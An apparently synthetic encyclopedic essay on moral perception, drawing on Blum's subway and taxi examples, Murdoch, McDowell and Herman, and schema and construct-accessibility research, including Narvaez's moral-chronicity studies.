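# Moral perception: how schemas, scripts and social categories shape what people notice as morally important, and whether AI systems could notice it too

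## What moral perception is

Moral perception is noticing the moral features of a particular situation before, or without, deliberate reasoning. A moral feature is a fact, such as someone's pain or a broken promise, that counts morally for or against some response. Philosophers and psychologists study moral perception because good principles are of little use to someone who doesn't notice when they apply. It is still disputed whether this noticing is perception in the strict sense, like seeing that a chair is brown.

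Later writers keep returning to an example that the philosopher Lawrence Blum published in 1991, which Jennifer Lyn Wright retells in Wisnewski's *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* (2007). John and Joan are sitting on a fairly full subway train. A woman stands nearby with two full bags of groceries that are quickly becoming too heavy for her to hold comfortably. John is aware of the woman but doesn't notice her distress, while Joan does. Nothing blocks John's view, and his eyesight may be as good as Joan's, but he has missed a fact that bears on what he should do.

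In Blum's other example, a man waiting for a taxi gets into one that stops for him. He sees only later that the driver passed over a Black woman and her child to pick him up. Rankin (2015), in *Cab Driver Ordered to Pay $25,000 for Refusing to Serve Black Family*, reports a similar case from New York in October 2013. When Cynthia Jordan and her two daughters tried to enter a cab, the driver locked the doors, switched off his on-duty light and told Jordan he was going off duty to use the bathroom. He then drove forward 25 feet and picked up two white women, whose situation was roughly that of Blum's passenger.

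The taxi case is harder than the train case. The woman on the train shows her discomfort in how she stands and holds the bags. The wrong at the taxi stop lies in the relation between two events, the driving past and the stopping, and in the driver's reason for both, so the passenger has to connect them. If he only works this out on the ride home, his discovery looks more like inference than perception, which makes the example a borderline case under the definition. The taxi case may also call on a different ability. The philosopher Peggy DesAutels (1998) argues in *Psychologies of Moral Perceivers* that people pick out morally relevant features in at least two ways. "Concrete" perceivers respond to the details of a situation through low-level, bodily habits of thought, while "abstract" perceivers apply theories that they can put into words. A person can have one ability without much of the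 other, so someone with a ready theory of racial discrimination might recognize the wrong at the taxi stop at once and still miss the discomfort of the woman with the bags.

### Noticing, judging and acting

Joan notices the woman's distress, judges what it calls for (such as giving up her seat or taking one of the bags), and acts. Each of these steps can fail separately. One passenger notices the distress but wrongly concludes that the woman would rather be left alone. Another concludes that he ought to stand up but stays seated out of shyness. To an observer, both look just like John, who never noticed the distress. A man who gets up because his stop is next also frees a seat without having noticed anything. Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of what a person perceived.

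Blum (1994), in *Moral Perception and Particularity*, uses the separation to criticise his own field. He argues that moral philosophers have concentrated on rules, choice, impartiality and obligation, and have paid little attention to how people come to see a situation in a particular way. An agent may deliberate skilfully and test her principles by the strictest standards, but this may not help her if she misreads the situation or fails to see it as a moral one. For Blum, whether people see or miss the moral features of a situation is one of the most important moral differences between them.

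Blum uses "moral judgment" to mean the process that connects a general rule to a particular case. More commonly, the term means a conclusion that something is right, wrong, good or bad, which a person reaches from the features she has noticed. On the common usage, Joan's awareness of the woman's distress is a moral perception, and her conclusion that she ought to offer her seat is a moral judgment.

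The two can be very close. Blum writes that Joan's perception "already provides her with a reason for action", and Wright adds that if the distress is the only morally relevant feature, perceiving it is enough, other things being equal, for an appropriate response. But if Joan has a sprained ankle, or an old man is standing next to the woman, she has competing considerations to weigh, and she can see each of them clearly without knowing how they balance.

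Psychologists have a finer division of the same ground. Earlier research on moral development had centred on reasoning, and researchers found that people who reasoned at an advanced level did not always behave accordingly. James Rest, a psychologist, responded in 1983 with a model of four components that together produce moral behaviour:

| Component | What it involves | How it could fail on the train |
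|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Reading the moral import of the situation | John does not register the distress |
| Judgement | Working out which response is morally right | A passenger decides that seats belong to whoever sat down first |
| Motivation | Giving the moral response priority over other aims | A passenger would rather finish his chapter |
| Implementation | Carrying the response through | A passenger means to offer his seat and loses his nerve |

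Other versions of the model change some of the names. Narvaez (2009), in *Assessing Ethical Skills*, calls the last two components "focus" and "action".

Moral perception is only part of moral sensitivity, the first component of Rest's model. That component includes picking up cues from the surroundings and from other people's expressions and points of view, but also working through possible actions and their consequences, which can be slow and deliberate. The term "moral sensitivity" is also commonly used in a narrower sense, for a lasting ability to recognise, without prompting, that a situation has moral features and which ones they are. In this sense, a moral perception is a single exercise of that ability.

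Testing the hypothesis that the four components are distinct requires a separate measure of each, because a person's score for moral reasoning does not measure what they notice unaided. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) draws on the records of 385 students in a dental ethics curriculum. It assesses sensitivity from transcripts of the students' responses to a dedicated measure near the end of their third year, judgement and motivation from scores before and after the teaching, and implementation from the students' performance.

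Much experimental work on morality doesn't test what people notice. DesAutels (2012) points out in *Moral Perception and Responsiveness* that researchers usually give people a paragraph of text and ask them to reason about the situation it describes. The writer of the paragraph has already chosen which facts to include. Anyone who reads that "a woman in obvious distress is struggling with two heavy bags" has been told what Joan had to notice for herself. Such studies can reveal a good deal about judgement, but they don't show whether the same people would have noticed anything on the train.

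### Schemas, scripts, social categories and salience

What people notice depends partly on what they already know. A schema is organised knowledge about a kind of thing, person or situation, which people use to interpret new cases and to fill in what they do not observe. Most readers of Blum's example will have assumed that the standing woman had no free seat within reach. The train in the retelling is only "fairly full", and readers fill in the rest from their schema for crowded trains. People also fill in details this way when they look at a real carriage. Experiments are needed to show how a particular schema comes into play at a particular moment.

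A script is a schema for a familiar sequence of events, with roles and expected steps. At a taxi stop, people wait, a cab pulls up, whoever has waited longest gets in, and the passenger names a destination. A passenger who knows this script can recognise that a driver broke it by picking him up ahead of people who had waited longer. But he also has a reason not to look further, because he waited and a cab came, as he expected.

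A social category is a group, such as a race, sex, age or occupation, that an observer assigns a person to and bases expectations on. The historian John Hope Franklin, the first Black member of the Cosmos Club, recalled that a woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat, although all the club's attendants were in uniform. Her assumption about a Black man at the club seems to have outweighed the evidence of the uniforms. Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, describes a general pattern in which people who hold a stereotype of a group see the stereotyped trait in members who lack it and fail to see the opposite trait in members who have it. But a passenger who guesses that a frail old man would welcome a seat is also using a social category, and will often be right.

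Schemas, scripts and categories all affect moral salience, the degree to which a moral feature stands out to an observer and draws attention. Something can be more or less salient than its moral importance warrants. The woman's distress matters just as much when John overlooks it as when Joan sees it, but it is salient only to Joan. A ringing telephone may be the most salient thing in the carriage and have no moral weight.

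People can also see a wrong where there is none. Rice (2002), in *Education in Moral Perception*, recalls research from the early 1990s in which teachers carefully divided their classroom time equally between girls and boys. When researchers asked the boys about it, the vast majority said the teacher had given the girls much more attention. Rice thinks the boys had grown used to the larger share, so equal treatment looked to them like a loss. If she is right, they noticed a departure from what they expected and mistook it for unfairness. An account of moral perception has to cover errors like this as well as oversights like John's.

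### Three different claims

The phrase "people perceive moral features" can mean that people attend to moral features, that they quickly classify situations in moral terms, or that they literally see moral properties such as wrongness. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for one is often presented as though it supported the others.

The claim about attention is the most modest. In *Seeing Wrongness* (2024), the philosopher Josefa Toribio examines a version of it from two other philosophers, Vance and Werner. They hold that perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to whatever makes a moral difference in a scene, and that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements and decisions. In one of their cases, a car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The colour red has no moral significance, but that the light was red bears on how the driver acted,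 and a morally alert witness will tend to notice it.

Useful evidence would include where people look, what they can report afterwards and what they miss. It is hard to show that moral relevance, rather than some other feature, draws their attention. A cat on fire will catch almost anyone's eye, even if they see nothing wrong in setting it alight, so an experiment has to compare scenes that are equally bright, surprising and upsetting. Directing people's attention deliberately also helps. If someone points John to the woman's hands and he then offers her his seat, he was probably attending to the wrong thing before. If he looks closely and still registers nothing, the problem was something else. Even a clear pattern of attention doesn't show what caused it. Toribio argues that thought and background knowledge explain most of the evidence so far, and perceptual processes explain rather little.

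Timing studies can test the claim that people classify situations quickly. Researchers can measure how long people need to sort situations into wrong and acceptable, how brief a glimpse is enough, or how soon brain responses to the two begin to differ. They also need a comparison with equally familiar non-moral sorting, since people do many well-practised things fast. A positive result would show that the classification is fast, but several explanations could account for that speed. For example, a person who reads a sentence about drowning kittens for fun can recognise instantly that it is wrong, without seeing anyone do it. Noticing can also be slow, as when the taxi passenger in Blum's example classifies the event late but correctly.

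The boldest claim, which philosophers call contentful moral perception, is that a passer-by who watches the cat burn can see the act as wrong in much the way that she sees it as violent. Evidence for this would have to show that moral properties affect how things look, beyond any difference in what people attend to, remember or conclude afterwards. If a scene looks different to someone after moral training, her experience may now represent wrongness. But she may instead be attending to other parts of the scene, which Toribio notes is a standard reply to arguments of this form. The more of the difference the claim about attention can explain, the less reason the contrast gives for thinking that she also sees wrongness.

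Blum's train example does not settle whether people literally perceive moral properties, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Distress is a psychological state, and someone could see that a woman is in distress without seeing anything about what is owed to her. Wright, who thinks people do literally perceive moral properties, observes that Blum seems not to say how to understand the seeing. Everyday language does not settle the question either. Lincoln (2020) complains in *Reconsidering Moral Perception* that "seeing" that something is wrong shifts between a literal and a metaphorical sense, and thinks this hides a serious question. People who see a chair find it very hard to doubt that it is there. If they saw wrongness in the same way, their moral views would seem to come already justified, including views they had absorbed from an unjust society.

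A further question is whether such an experience justifies a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* defines the positive answer as the thesis that sensory experience justifies some moral beliefs without any inference. Measurements of attention or speed can't establish that thesis, because it concerns what makes a belief reasonable. The boys in Rice's example were presumably sincere about how their lessons had seemed to them, but they were wrong about who got the teacher's time.

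## How philosophers explain what stands out as morally important

John and Joan see the same woman on a train, but only Joan notices that the woman is struggling. Iris Murdoch, John McDowell and Barbara Herman explain this kind of failure differently. On Murdoch's account, John lacks the habit of attending fairly to other people. On McDowell's account, he lacks a trained sensitivity that nobody could write down as a set of rules. On Herman's account, he either never learned a rule that marks other people's need as important, or learned it and didn't use it.

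### Murdoch on attention

Murdoch's best-known example comes from "The Idea of Perfection", an essay in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reprints the passage, in which a mother, M, feels hostile to her daughter-in-law, D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, and thinks her son has married beneath him, though she behaves beautifully to D. Then it occurs to M that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, so she decides to look again. Gradually D comes to seem simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified.

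Murdoch adds that D may have emigrated or died, so M's conduct towards her cannot reveal the change. Murdoch built the example this way to oppose philosophers who located moral life in choices and the outward acts that follow from them. She thinks M has plainly been doing something, although by their standard M has done nothing. She considers it moral activity because M was trying to see D justly, which M could do well or badly. In ordinary cases, how people see others also affects how they act, because they can choose only among the possibilities they see, and much of a choice is therefore settled before it arises.

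Murdoch calls this work "attention", a term she took from the French philosopher Simone Weil for a just and loving way of looking at an individual. The usual obstacle is the self, with its fantasies, vanity and resentment. If that is John's trouble, it started long before he boarded the train. A man who has spent years absorbed in his own affairs may notice little in a crowded carriage beyond the noise and jostling, and telling him to concentrate won't change much.

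M's second view of D could be the mistaken one. A mother-in-law who wants peace in the family might relabel D's bad manners as spontaneity. Murdoch concedes that some observers would say M was deluding herself, but says she is imagining a case in which love or justice moved M. So the example shows that an inner change can be a moral achievement, but not how to tell an achievement from wishful thinking. M's change is also slow and reflective, so it is more a preparation for moral perception than an instance of it. If D visited again, M would notice different things about her. Later philosophers have developed this idea into attentional moral perception, the view that moral training changes what people attend to without making them literally see moral properties.

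### McDowell on sensitivity and silencing

McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) begins with a kind person, who reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. She does so because the situation requires it, not out of blind habit, so she must be aware of the requirement each time. McDowell calls this reliable awareness "a sort of perceptual capacity". The kind person needn't have the word "kind" in mind, as long as she sees what she does as the thing to do.

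McDowell argues that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all. Kindness, for example, requires sensitivity to rights as well as feelings, though rights might seem to concern only fairness. Suppose a man will be upset if Joan asks him to give up a seat to which a disabled passenger has a right. Someone who responded only to feelings would wrongly let him keep it. A kind person therefore has to recognise rights too, and know when a right is what matters. Since any moral features can occur together, McDowell concludes that virtue is a single complex sensitivity.

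McDowell explains salience with the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. Her concern for her friends and her awareness that this friend is in trouble make sense of her action. But she had other concerns, and other facts about the evening could have engaged them. McDowell therefore adds an earlier stage to the explanation, in which her whole conception of how to live makes one of the relevant facts, her friend's trouble, stand out from the rest. Similarly, Joan may know that she is tired, that she has six stops to go and that a woman near her is struggling with her bags, but only the last fact stands out to her as a reason to act.

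According to McDowell, a fully virtuous person in Joan's place would not weigh her tiredness against the woman's need. When a situation requires something of her, the requirement silences the considerations on the other side, so that they no longer count as reasons at all. He draws on Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, the condition of someone who does the right thing by overcoming a wish to do otherwise. If a brave person weighed the danger and felt a matching inclination to run, McDowell argues, nothing would distinguish her from a merely continent one.

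The brave person still cares about her survival, even when the danger is silenced as a reason to hold back. How serious a danger is also helps determine whether courage requires facing it. If Joan has a badly sprained ankle, perhaps she isn't required to stand. Her ankle stops being a reason to stay seated only if, all things considered, she ought to get up.

The passenger who stays put out of shyness still concludes that he ought to offer his seat. On Rest's four-component model, he could notice and judge exactly as Joan does and fail only later. McDowell has to deny this because he holds that Joan's perception fully explains her action, so if the shy man saw the situation just as she does, he would stand up. Following Aristotle, McDowell says that the man does "in a way" perceive what she perceives, but that a contrary desire clouds his appreciation of it.

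People surely sometimes act against a reason they fully appreciate. McDowell accepts that this happens when someone has weighed reasons and found one better, but replies that the virtuous person doesn't arrive at their view of a situation by weighing. This reply is consistent, but if failing to act is enough to show that someone's perception was imperfect, no experiment could find a person who perceived as Joan does and did nothing. Researchers who want to measure noticing separately from acting need a weaker definition of noticing, such as being able to report the distress.

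McDowell's other main claim is that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows. He rejects the view that she deduces what to do from a general principle and a fact that falls under it. He thinks that however subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. The rule "Offer your seat to anyone struggling with heavy bags" is wrong if the person is about to get off the train, and an exception for that case would soon need its own exceptions.

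So John's problem isn't that he is missing a premise. Joan may still be able to help him, because McDowell thinks argument can change how someone sees a case. She could describe the case skilfully or remind him why a concept matters, although neither would compel him to agree as a proof would. Seeing the case rightly can take effort for a virtuous person too.

### Herman's rules of moral salience

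Herman is a Kantian, and Kantian ethics seems to offer little to someone in John's position. A Kantian agent formulates a maxim, the principle on which she proposes to act, and asks whether she could will that everyone act on it. The result depends on which maxim she tests. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, traces this worry to Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out in the 1950s that any action fits many descriptions. A man who poisons a household through its water supply is also operating a pump and moving his arm, and there is nothing wrong with a maxim of moving one's arm. Jonathan Dancy later added that Kant's test can't tell anyone which considerations are morally relevant. John could test the maxim "I will sit down when I find a free seat", find that it passes, and never learn that he had left something out.

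In "The Practice of Moral Judgment" (1985), Herman argues that agents need what she calls "rules of moral salience" before they can apply the test. People acquire these rules through upbringing and moral training. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed*, gives their general form as "x is morally salient", where x is a natural feature such as a lie, a theft or someone's need of help. The rules pick out what Herman calls the "moral marks" of a situation, which the agent then includes in her maxim. Herman insists that rules of moral salience are not moral rules, since they don't settle what anyone should do.

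Joan may have learned as a child that it matters when someone nearby is struggling. On the train, this rule would make the woman's distress stand out, so when Joan considered keeping her seat, her maxim would be to stay comfortable while someone in difficulty stood next to her. She would test that maxim, reject it and get up. John may have no such rule, or his may not have operated. Herman's later book, *Moral Literacy*, develops these ideas further. In a review also titled *Moral Literacy*, Martin (2007) finds a Kantian theory of virtue gradually emerging from the book's essays.

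*Mistakes We Make* calls what happens to John on this account a "perceptual failure". The agent takes the situation to be morally neutral, so he never starts the reasoning that would have shown him he had an obligation, and he does wrong without intending to.

Another Kantian, Onora O'Neill, thinks this kind of noticing lies outside practical judgment. Noticing that a child is being bullied is important, she says, but the person who notices still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner replies that noticing and deciding are not so separate. Someone who sees the scene as bullying rather than teasing already has a good idea that laughing along would be the wrong response.

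A harder problem is where the rules come from. If people learn them from those around them, a prejudiced society will hand down prejudiced rules. Someone brought up to think it normal for taxi drivers to pass over Black passengers may have no rule that makes the refusal in Blum's taxi example stand out. Herman answers that the rules rest on more than custom. She connects them with what Kant called the "fact of reason", our awareness of the moral law and of ourselves as moral agents. Vaccarino Bremner doubts that Kant's text supports this, because the law Kant meant there appears to be the categorical imperative itself, which the rules were supposed to supplement.

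She prefers to build on Kant's idea of reflective judgment, in which a person meets a case that fits none of their existing concepts and forms a new one for it. People can then use cases to correct their rules as well as apply rules to cases. This would explain how the taxi passenger could learn to recognise a kind of wrong that nobody had taught him to look for, but not why some people learn from such a case and others dismiss it.

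### Does "she sees it" explain anything?

Saying that Joan noticed the distress because she is sensitive to distress explains little, much like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so. This objection applies less to Murdoch, who names causes of failure, such as jealousy and self-absorption, that one could look for independently. It applies most directly to McDowell, who thinks the demand for a mechanism often rests on a mistake.

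McDowell's argument comes from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. We imagine that a mechanism in his mind makes him continue correctly. But what he has written so far doesn't rule out that he will later write 1000, 1004, 1008 and insist that he is doing the same as before. We are rightly confident that he won't. McDowell argues that the imagined mechanism adds nothing to this confidence, which rests on shared human reactions and a shared sense of what is similar to what. If that is true even in arithmetic, we have no reason to think less of moral judgments for depending on such a shared sense too.

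After seeing a few examples of kindness and hearing some talk about them, children learn to recognise kindness in situations unlike any they have met. This is remarkable, but McDowell replies that it would be no less remarkable if they had to work out from those few examples a universal formula that no adult can state.

These are good arguments against thinking that a hidden rule guarantees correct judgment. They give much less reason to dismiss causal questions, such as why Joan notices the woman on Tuesday but misses someone just like her on Friday after a bad night. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism could give scientific grounds for predicting what the pupil will write. He denies that a mechanism makes the answer correct or explains the pupil's sense that he is going on in the same way. A psychologist can agree with him and still investigate how noticing works.

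Tsu, who sides with McDowell against rules, accepts that his side needs to give such an account. He finds one in the work of Paul Churchland, who drew on connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. A network that has been trained on many examples of a category can respond to a prototype, a cluster of features that typical members tend to share. For example, someone's need for a seat might show in strained arms, a shifting grip, old age or an anxious look at the occupied seats. No single sign has to be present, and a person can recognise the need without a rule that lists the signs.

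### Rules, sensitivities and schemas

Tsu makes two main arguments against Herman. Almost anything can become morally salient in the right circumstances, even wearing yellow shoelaces, if a man has promised his girlfriend to wear them on a date. No finite list of rules would include shoelaces. Herman could answer that the rule about promises covers them, but Tsu points out that a man who sincerely holds that rule may still forget the shoelaces after a long day, and put them on as soon as she reminds him. So someone can have a rule and still not notice when it applies. This seems right, although fatigue would equally dull a sensitivity that doesn't depend on rules.

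Tsu's other argument is that the rules have exceptions. Pain is usually salient, but it isn't particularly salient when a nurse draws blood, and neither is a lie in a game of bluffing. A rule that marked them as salient anyway would produce what he calls "moral hallucination". The nurse is a doubtful counterexample, because the pain still gives her some reason to be gentle. The game is a better one, but Herman expects exceptions. In a passage that Tsu quotes, she writes that rules meant to guide a normal agent's perception "cannot be very complex". A simple rule that sometimes draws attention to the wrong thing can still be useful if the agent then thinks about what she has noticed.

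Other defenders of rules have tried to write the exceptions in. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that wise people have limited minds, so the features they reliably detect must be few enough to list. Under such a rule, keeping a promise might count in favour of an act unless the promise was coerced, though even a coerced promise would count if the coercion was meant to protect the innocent. Tsu replies that such clauses multiply quickly, and that when he promises to meet his wife for dinner, he never checks whether anyone forced him to promise. In his view, a wise person needs to respond only to the few features that are present, as an art critic does in front of a painting.

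Explicit rules are even less help under time pressure. In *Moral Perception and Responsiveness*, DesAutels argues that explicit rules formulated in advance can't solve what she calls the framing problem, or how people settle what is relevant in a situation. People have to frame situations in real time, and they can't always consciously direct what they perceive. A passenger who had to go through a list of rules wouldn't finish before the woman got off. But Herman's account doesn't require Joan to recite a list. If she learned the rule early and well, she may simply notice the woman's distress.

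Herman's rules look a lot like schemas, which are learned, shape how a person takes in a situation before she deliberates, and can mislead her. In these respects, the psychology of schemas supports Herman's claim that moral noticing has a learned structure. But people often can't state their schemas, and they apply them to cases that fit only roughly. In these ways, schemas are closer to McDowell's sensitivity than to a rule of the form "x is morally salient". If schemas do explain why particular people notice or miss particular things, that also counts against any suggestion that looking for a mechanism is pointless.

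Part of the remaining dispute may depend on what counts as a rule. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that since finite people learn to use moral concepts, the cases must share some pattern, even if it is only a long list of alternatives. Tsu objects that such a list can't explain why some cases are more typical than others. A formula that gave each feature a weight could explain this, and in principle a formula of that sort might describe a trained network. But nobody could teach it to a child or consult it in an everyday situation. So the cases could share a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim, even if no principle guides people in the way McDowell rejects.

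Rules that people can state may matter more when they talk to each other. Andy Clark argues that such rules give people who disagree a starting point for solving a moral problem together. In his example, Muslim parents want their daughter excused from school events that involve physical closeness to boys, and the head teacher would rather let the girl decide. Clark thinks each side must spell out the principles behind its view. Tsu replies that people can also explain themselves through stories or particular circumstances. A principle can be useful in that conversation even if it didn't determine what either side first noticed.

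DesAutels bases her distinction between concrete and abstract perceivers on two competences, one embodied and one analytic, which she separates using findings from cognitive science. If she is right, people can miss morally important things for different reasons. Someone with a weak embodied competence might benefit from practice with real people and real scenes, and someone with a weak analytic competence from learning a theory of discrimination. But evidence that the two competences are separate in general doesn't show that moral noticing divides in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of situation, without telling them what to look for, and see whether those who miss the heavy bags are different people from those who miss the taxi driver's choice.

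## How schemas guide what people notice, and why people differ

If schemas explain why Joan notices the woman with the bags and John doesn't, psychologists should be able to describe how a schema has this effect and find a difference between John and Joan before they board the train. Work on schemas goes back to *Remembering* (1932), by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had English readers study a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it at intervals ranging from minutes to years. They shortened it, dropped the ghosts or explained them away, and turned canoes into boats. Bartlett concluded that they were rebuilding the story from what they already knew, and he called this organised knowledge a schema.

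### From cue to memory

Narvaez and Bock (2002) apply later schema theory to morality in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*. They think schemas form when people notice that certain things keep occurring together. A toddler learns which behaviour annoys her parents and which earns praise, and she is confused if a parent one day reacts the opposite way. A child who often sees people struggle with heavy things, and sees what helps them, could similarly form a schema for needing help.

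Years later, the schema becomes active when something resembles the situations that produced it. On the train, strained arms and a shifting grip may be enough. Nobody has to decide to activate a schema, and people often can't say afterwards which one they used. Related concepts become active with it, while competing ones become less active. In Narvaez and Bock's example, someone thinking in terms of equality and social justice is less likely to be thinking in terms of personal interest at the same moment. If this also works in reverse, a passenger intent on getting a seat may be slow to notice that someone else needs help.

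The active schema then guides attention. Joan looks from the woman's hands to her face and checks for an empty seat. Ewoldsen and Rhodes, in *Media Priming and Accessibility*, review evidence that attitudes have a similar effect. When an attitude comes to mind easily, people tend to notice the things it concerns. Noticing them brings the attitude to mind again, which keeps it easy to recall, whereas attitudes that people rarely use become harder to recall. So a habit of noticing can sustain itself, and perhaps a habit of overlooking can too.

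The details a schema fills in can also end up in memory. In 1981, the psychologists William Brewer and James Treyens left participants in a graduate student's office for about 35 seconds and then asked them what had been in it. Nearly a third remembered books, although there were none. They may have added the books only when they tried to remember the office, so the result doesn't show that they thought they saw books while they were there. The same doubt applies to any study that infers what people noticed from what they later recall.

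A schema can change with use. *Toward an integrative model of moral‐value perception* (Young, 2021) proposes that information that fits a schema and arouses little feeling changes the schema slightly and automatically. Information that contradicts the schema and arouses strong feeling tends to make people stop and think, but they often reinterpret the information to preserve the schema. For example, a man who thinks taxi drivers treat everyone alike might be upset to see a driver pass over a Black family, then decide the driver must not have seen them.

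### Availability, accessibility and applicability

The psychologist E. Tory Higgins identified three conditions that affect whether someone uses a piece of knowledge. The knowledge must be available, meaning the person has it stored in memory. It must be accessible enough, and it is more accessible the less outside stimulation it needs to become active. It must also be applicable, meaning its features overlap with those of the thing in front of the person.

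John could therefore overlook the woman's distress for any of three reasons. He may never have learned to recognise this kind of difficulty. He may have learned to recognise it but be slow to do so, especially with his mind on work. Or the woman may hide her discomfort so well that little in her appearance fits the schema. The second reason, low accessibility, would explain how someone could know one of Herman's rules of moral salience and still not use it.

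Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977), in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, showed why accessibility should be distinguished from applicability. Participants first had to remember certain words during what they thought was an unrelated task. For some, the words included favourable traits such as "adventurous", and for others, unfavourable traits such as "reckless". They then read about a man called Donald, whose risky hobbies could fit either description. Participants tended to describe and evaluate him in line with the words they had seen. When the trait words didn't apply to anything Donald did, it made no such difference whether they were favourable or unfavourable.

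People may apply a concept that fits a situation only weakly if it is highly accessible, meaning that it comes to mind easily. *Accessibility and Applicability* (Higgins and Brendl, 1995) tested this by having people read about someone whose behaviour fitted the concept "conceited" to varying degrees. Some participants used that concept habitually, and some of these were also reminded of it beforehand. Participants for whom the concept was highly accessible tended to see even vaguely conceited behaviour as conceited. Similarly, someone who often thinks about unfairness may notice faint signs of it that others miss, but may also see it where there is none.

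Eitam and Higgins, in *Motivation in Mental Accessibility*, later argued that these conditions leave out motivation. On their view, an event can stimulate a representation without making it active, that is, able to affect what a person thinks and does. A stimulated representation becomes active only if it matters to the person, because it bears on something she wants, on finding out what is true, or on controlling what happens. In one study they cite, reminding people of socialising changed how much effort they made only if they valued socialising. If they are right, John may have a schema for distress that is easily stimulated but has no effect on him, because nothing about the woman matters to him at that moment.

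### Recent and frequent prompts

Accessibility changes from minute to minute. In 1985, Higgins, John Bargh and Wendy Lombardi proposed a "synapse" model of these changes, in which each use of a concept raises its activation to the same maximum and the activation then declines. Frequent use slows the decline without raising the maximum.

Suppose Joan has heard several complaints this morning about selfish commuters. A minute after the last one, another passenger says everyone looks tired. Joan then sees a teenager stay seated while an old man stands. The teenager could be selfish or tired, and Joan's first impression will depend on which concept is more active in her mind.

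To illustrate, let the maximum be 100 units. "Tired" has come up once, and its activation halves every 30 seconds. "Selfish" has come up often, so its activation halves every 120 seconds. If *t* is the number of seconds since the remark about tiredness, the two levels are:

- tired: 100 × 2^(−*t*/30)
- selfish: 100 × 2^(−(*t* + 60)/120)

The extra 60 is there because Joan last heard about selfishness a minute earlier.

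| Seconds since the last remark | "Tired" | "Selfish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71 |
| 15 | 71 | 65 |
| 20 | 63 | 63 |
| 120 | 6 | 35 |

These numbers are all illustrative, and nobody has measured such units. The crossover is the important part. If the teenager catches Joan's eye after 15 seconds, she will probably see him as tired. If he catches it after two minutes, she will be more inclined to see him as selfish, although nothing about him has changed.

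Higgins, Bargh and Lombardi tested for this pattern by prompting one concept several times and then a competing one once, right before a delay. Participants then described behaviour that fitted both concepts. After about 15 seconds they tended to use the most recent concept, and after two minutes the one prompted more often. This counts against a simple version of a rival model, in which the mind stores concepts as if in a bin, with the most recently used on top. In that version, the recent concept should keep its advantage after any delay.

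People also differ in which concepts come to mind easily over months or years, a property psychologists call chronic accessibility. Bargh, Bond and colleagues (1986), in *The Additive Nature of Chronic and Temporary Sources of Construct Accessibility*, studied people who did or did not habitually think of others in terms of a particular trait, such as kindness. They found that a recent prompt and a lasting habit each contributed to the impressions people formed, and that the two effects added up. When Bargh, Lombardi and Higgins (1988) made the two compete, the recent prompt again had more influence at first and the habit had more later. So a poster about giving up seats might briefly make John as alert as Joan, but she would be more alert again once the poster's effect wore off.

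The synapse model implies that a prompt has no further effect once the concept returns to its resting level, which may be wrong. A connectionist model predicts that an old prompt leaves a trace that makes the concept easier to reactivate. DeCoster tested this prediction in *Rapid recovery of accessibility*. His experiment on attitudes found no such effect after one week or six weeks, but in his other experiment, trait prompts worked better if participants had received the same prompts six weeks earlier.

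### Moral character as chronic accessibility

Daniel Lapsley and Darcia Narvaez base a theory of moral character on these ideas. They claim that a person has a moral character when moral schemas are chronically accessible to her, so that she readily interprets social events in moral terms. Schemas become accessible through frequent experience, so people with different experiences notice different things. Lapsley and Narvaez speculate that parents help make moral schemas accessible by asking questions such as "What happened when you pushed your sister?" and by pointing out how a child's behaviour affects others. The theory would also explain why the unusually morally committed people Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed often said they "just knew" what to do.

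Narvaez, Lapsley and colleagues (2006) tested this claim in two studies in *Moral chronicity and social information processing*. They adapted a method from Higgins, King and Mavin (1982), who asked people to list the traits of someone they liked, someone they disliked and so on, and treated the traits listed first as chronically accessible. A week later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, the same people were more likely to mention and recall information that matched these traits.

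In their first study, Narvaez and colleagues gave the listing task to 254 American psychology students and took six traits from each student's earliest answers. They classed 61 students as "moral chronics" because three of their six traits were typical of good character, and 77 as "non-chronics" because none were. The students then saw 20 sentences for five seconds each, ten of them about virtuous behaviour, such as an accountant helping others without expecting a reward. The researchers told some students only to memorise the sentences, and told others to think first about why the people in them acted as they did.

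After two minutes of arithmetic, the students tried to recall the sentences using cues. Some cues named a trait, such as "kind" for the accountant, and others related to the person's work, such as "numbers". If a student had spontaneously thought "kind" while reading, the trait cue should help her more. The table shows the average recall of the virtue sentences, out of 15 points for each type of cue.

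| Instruction | Group | Trait cue | Work-related cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise only | Moral chronics | 5.42 | 2.03 |
| Memorise only | Non-chronics | 2.17 | 5.29 |
| Think about reasons, then memorise | Moral chronics | 4.20 | 4.43 |
| Think about reasons, then memorise | Non-chronics | 3.97 | 4.18 |

The groups differed sharply when they only had to memorise, but hardly at all when everyone had to think about reasons. Narvaez and colleagues infer that the chronics drew conclusions about character without being asked, and that the non-chronics could do so when the instructions led them to. The non-chronics seem a lot like John, who could probably explain why the woman is uncomfortable if someone asked him.

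The second study compared 20 students with high moral chronicity and 41 with low as they read stories on a screen. In the stories, someone either helped a relative by giving up a plan or refused to help. In one, Leroy has trained for months for a marathon. On the morning of the race, his cousin, whose father-in-law has just had a heart attack, asks him to mind a grocery store for the day. Leroy declines and runs the race.

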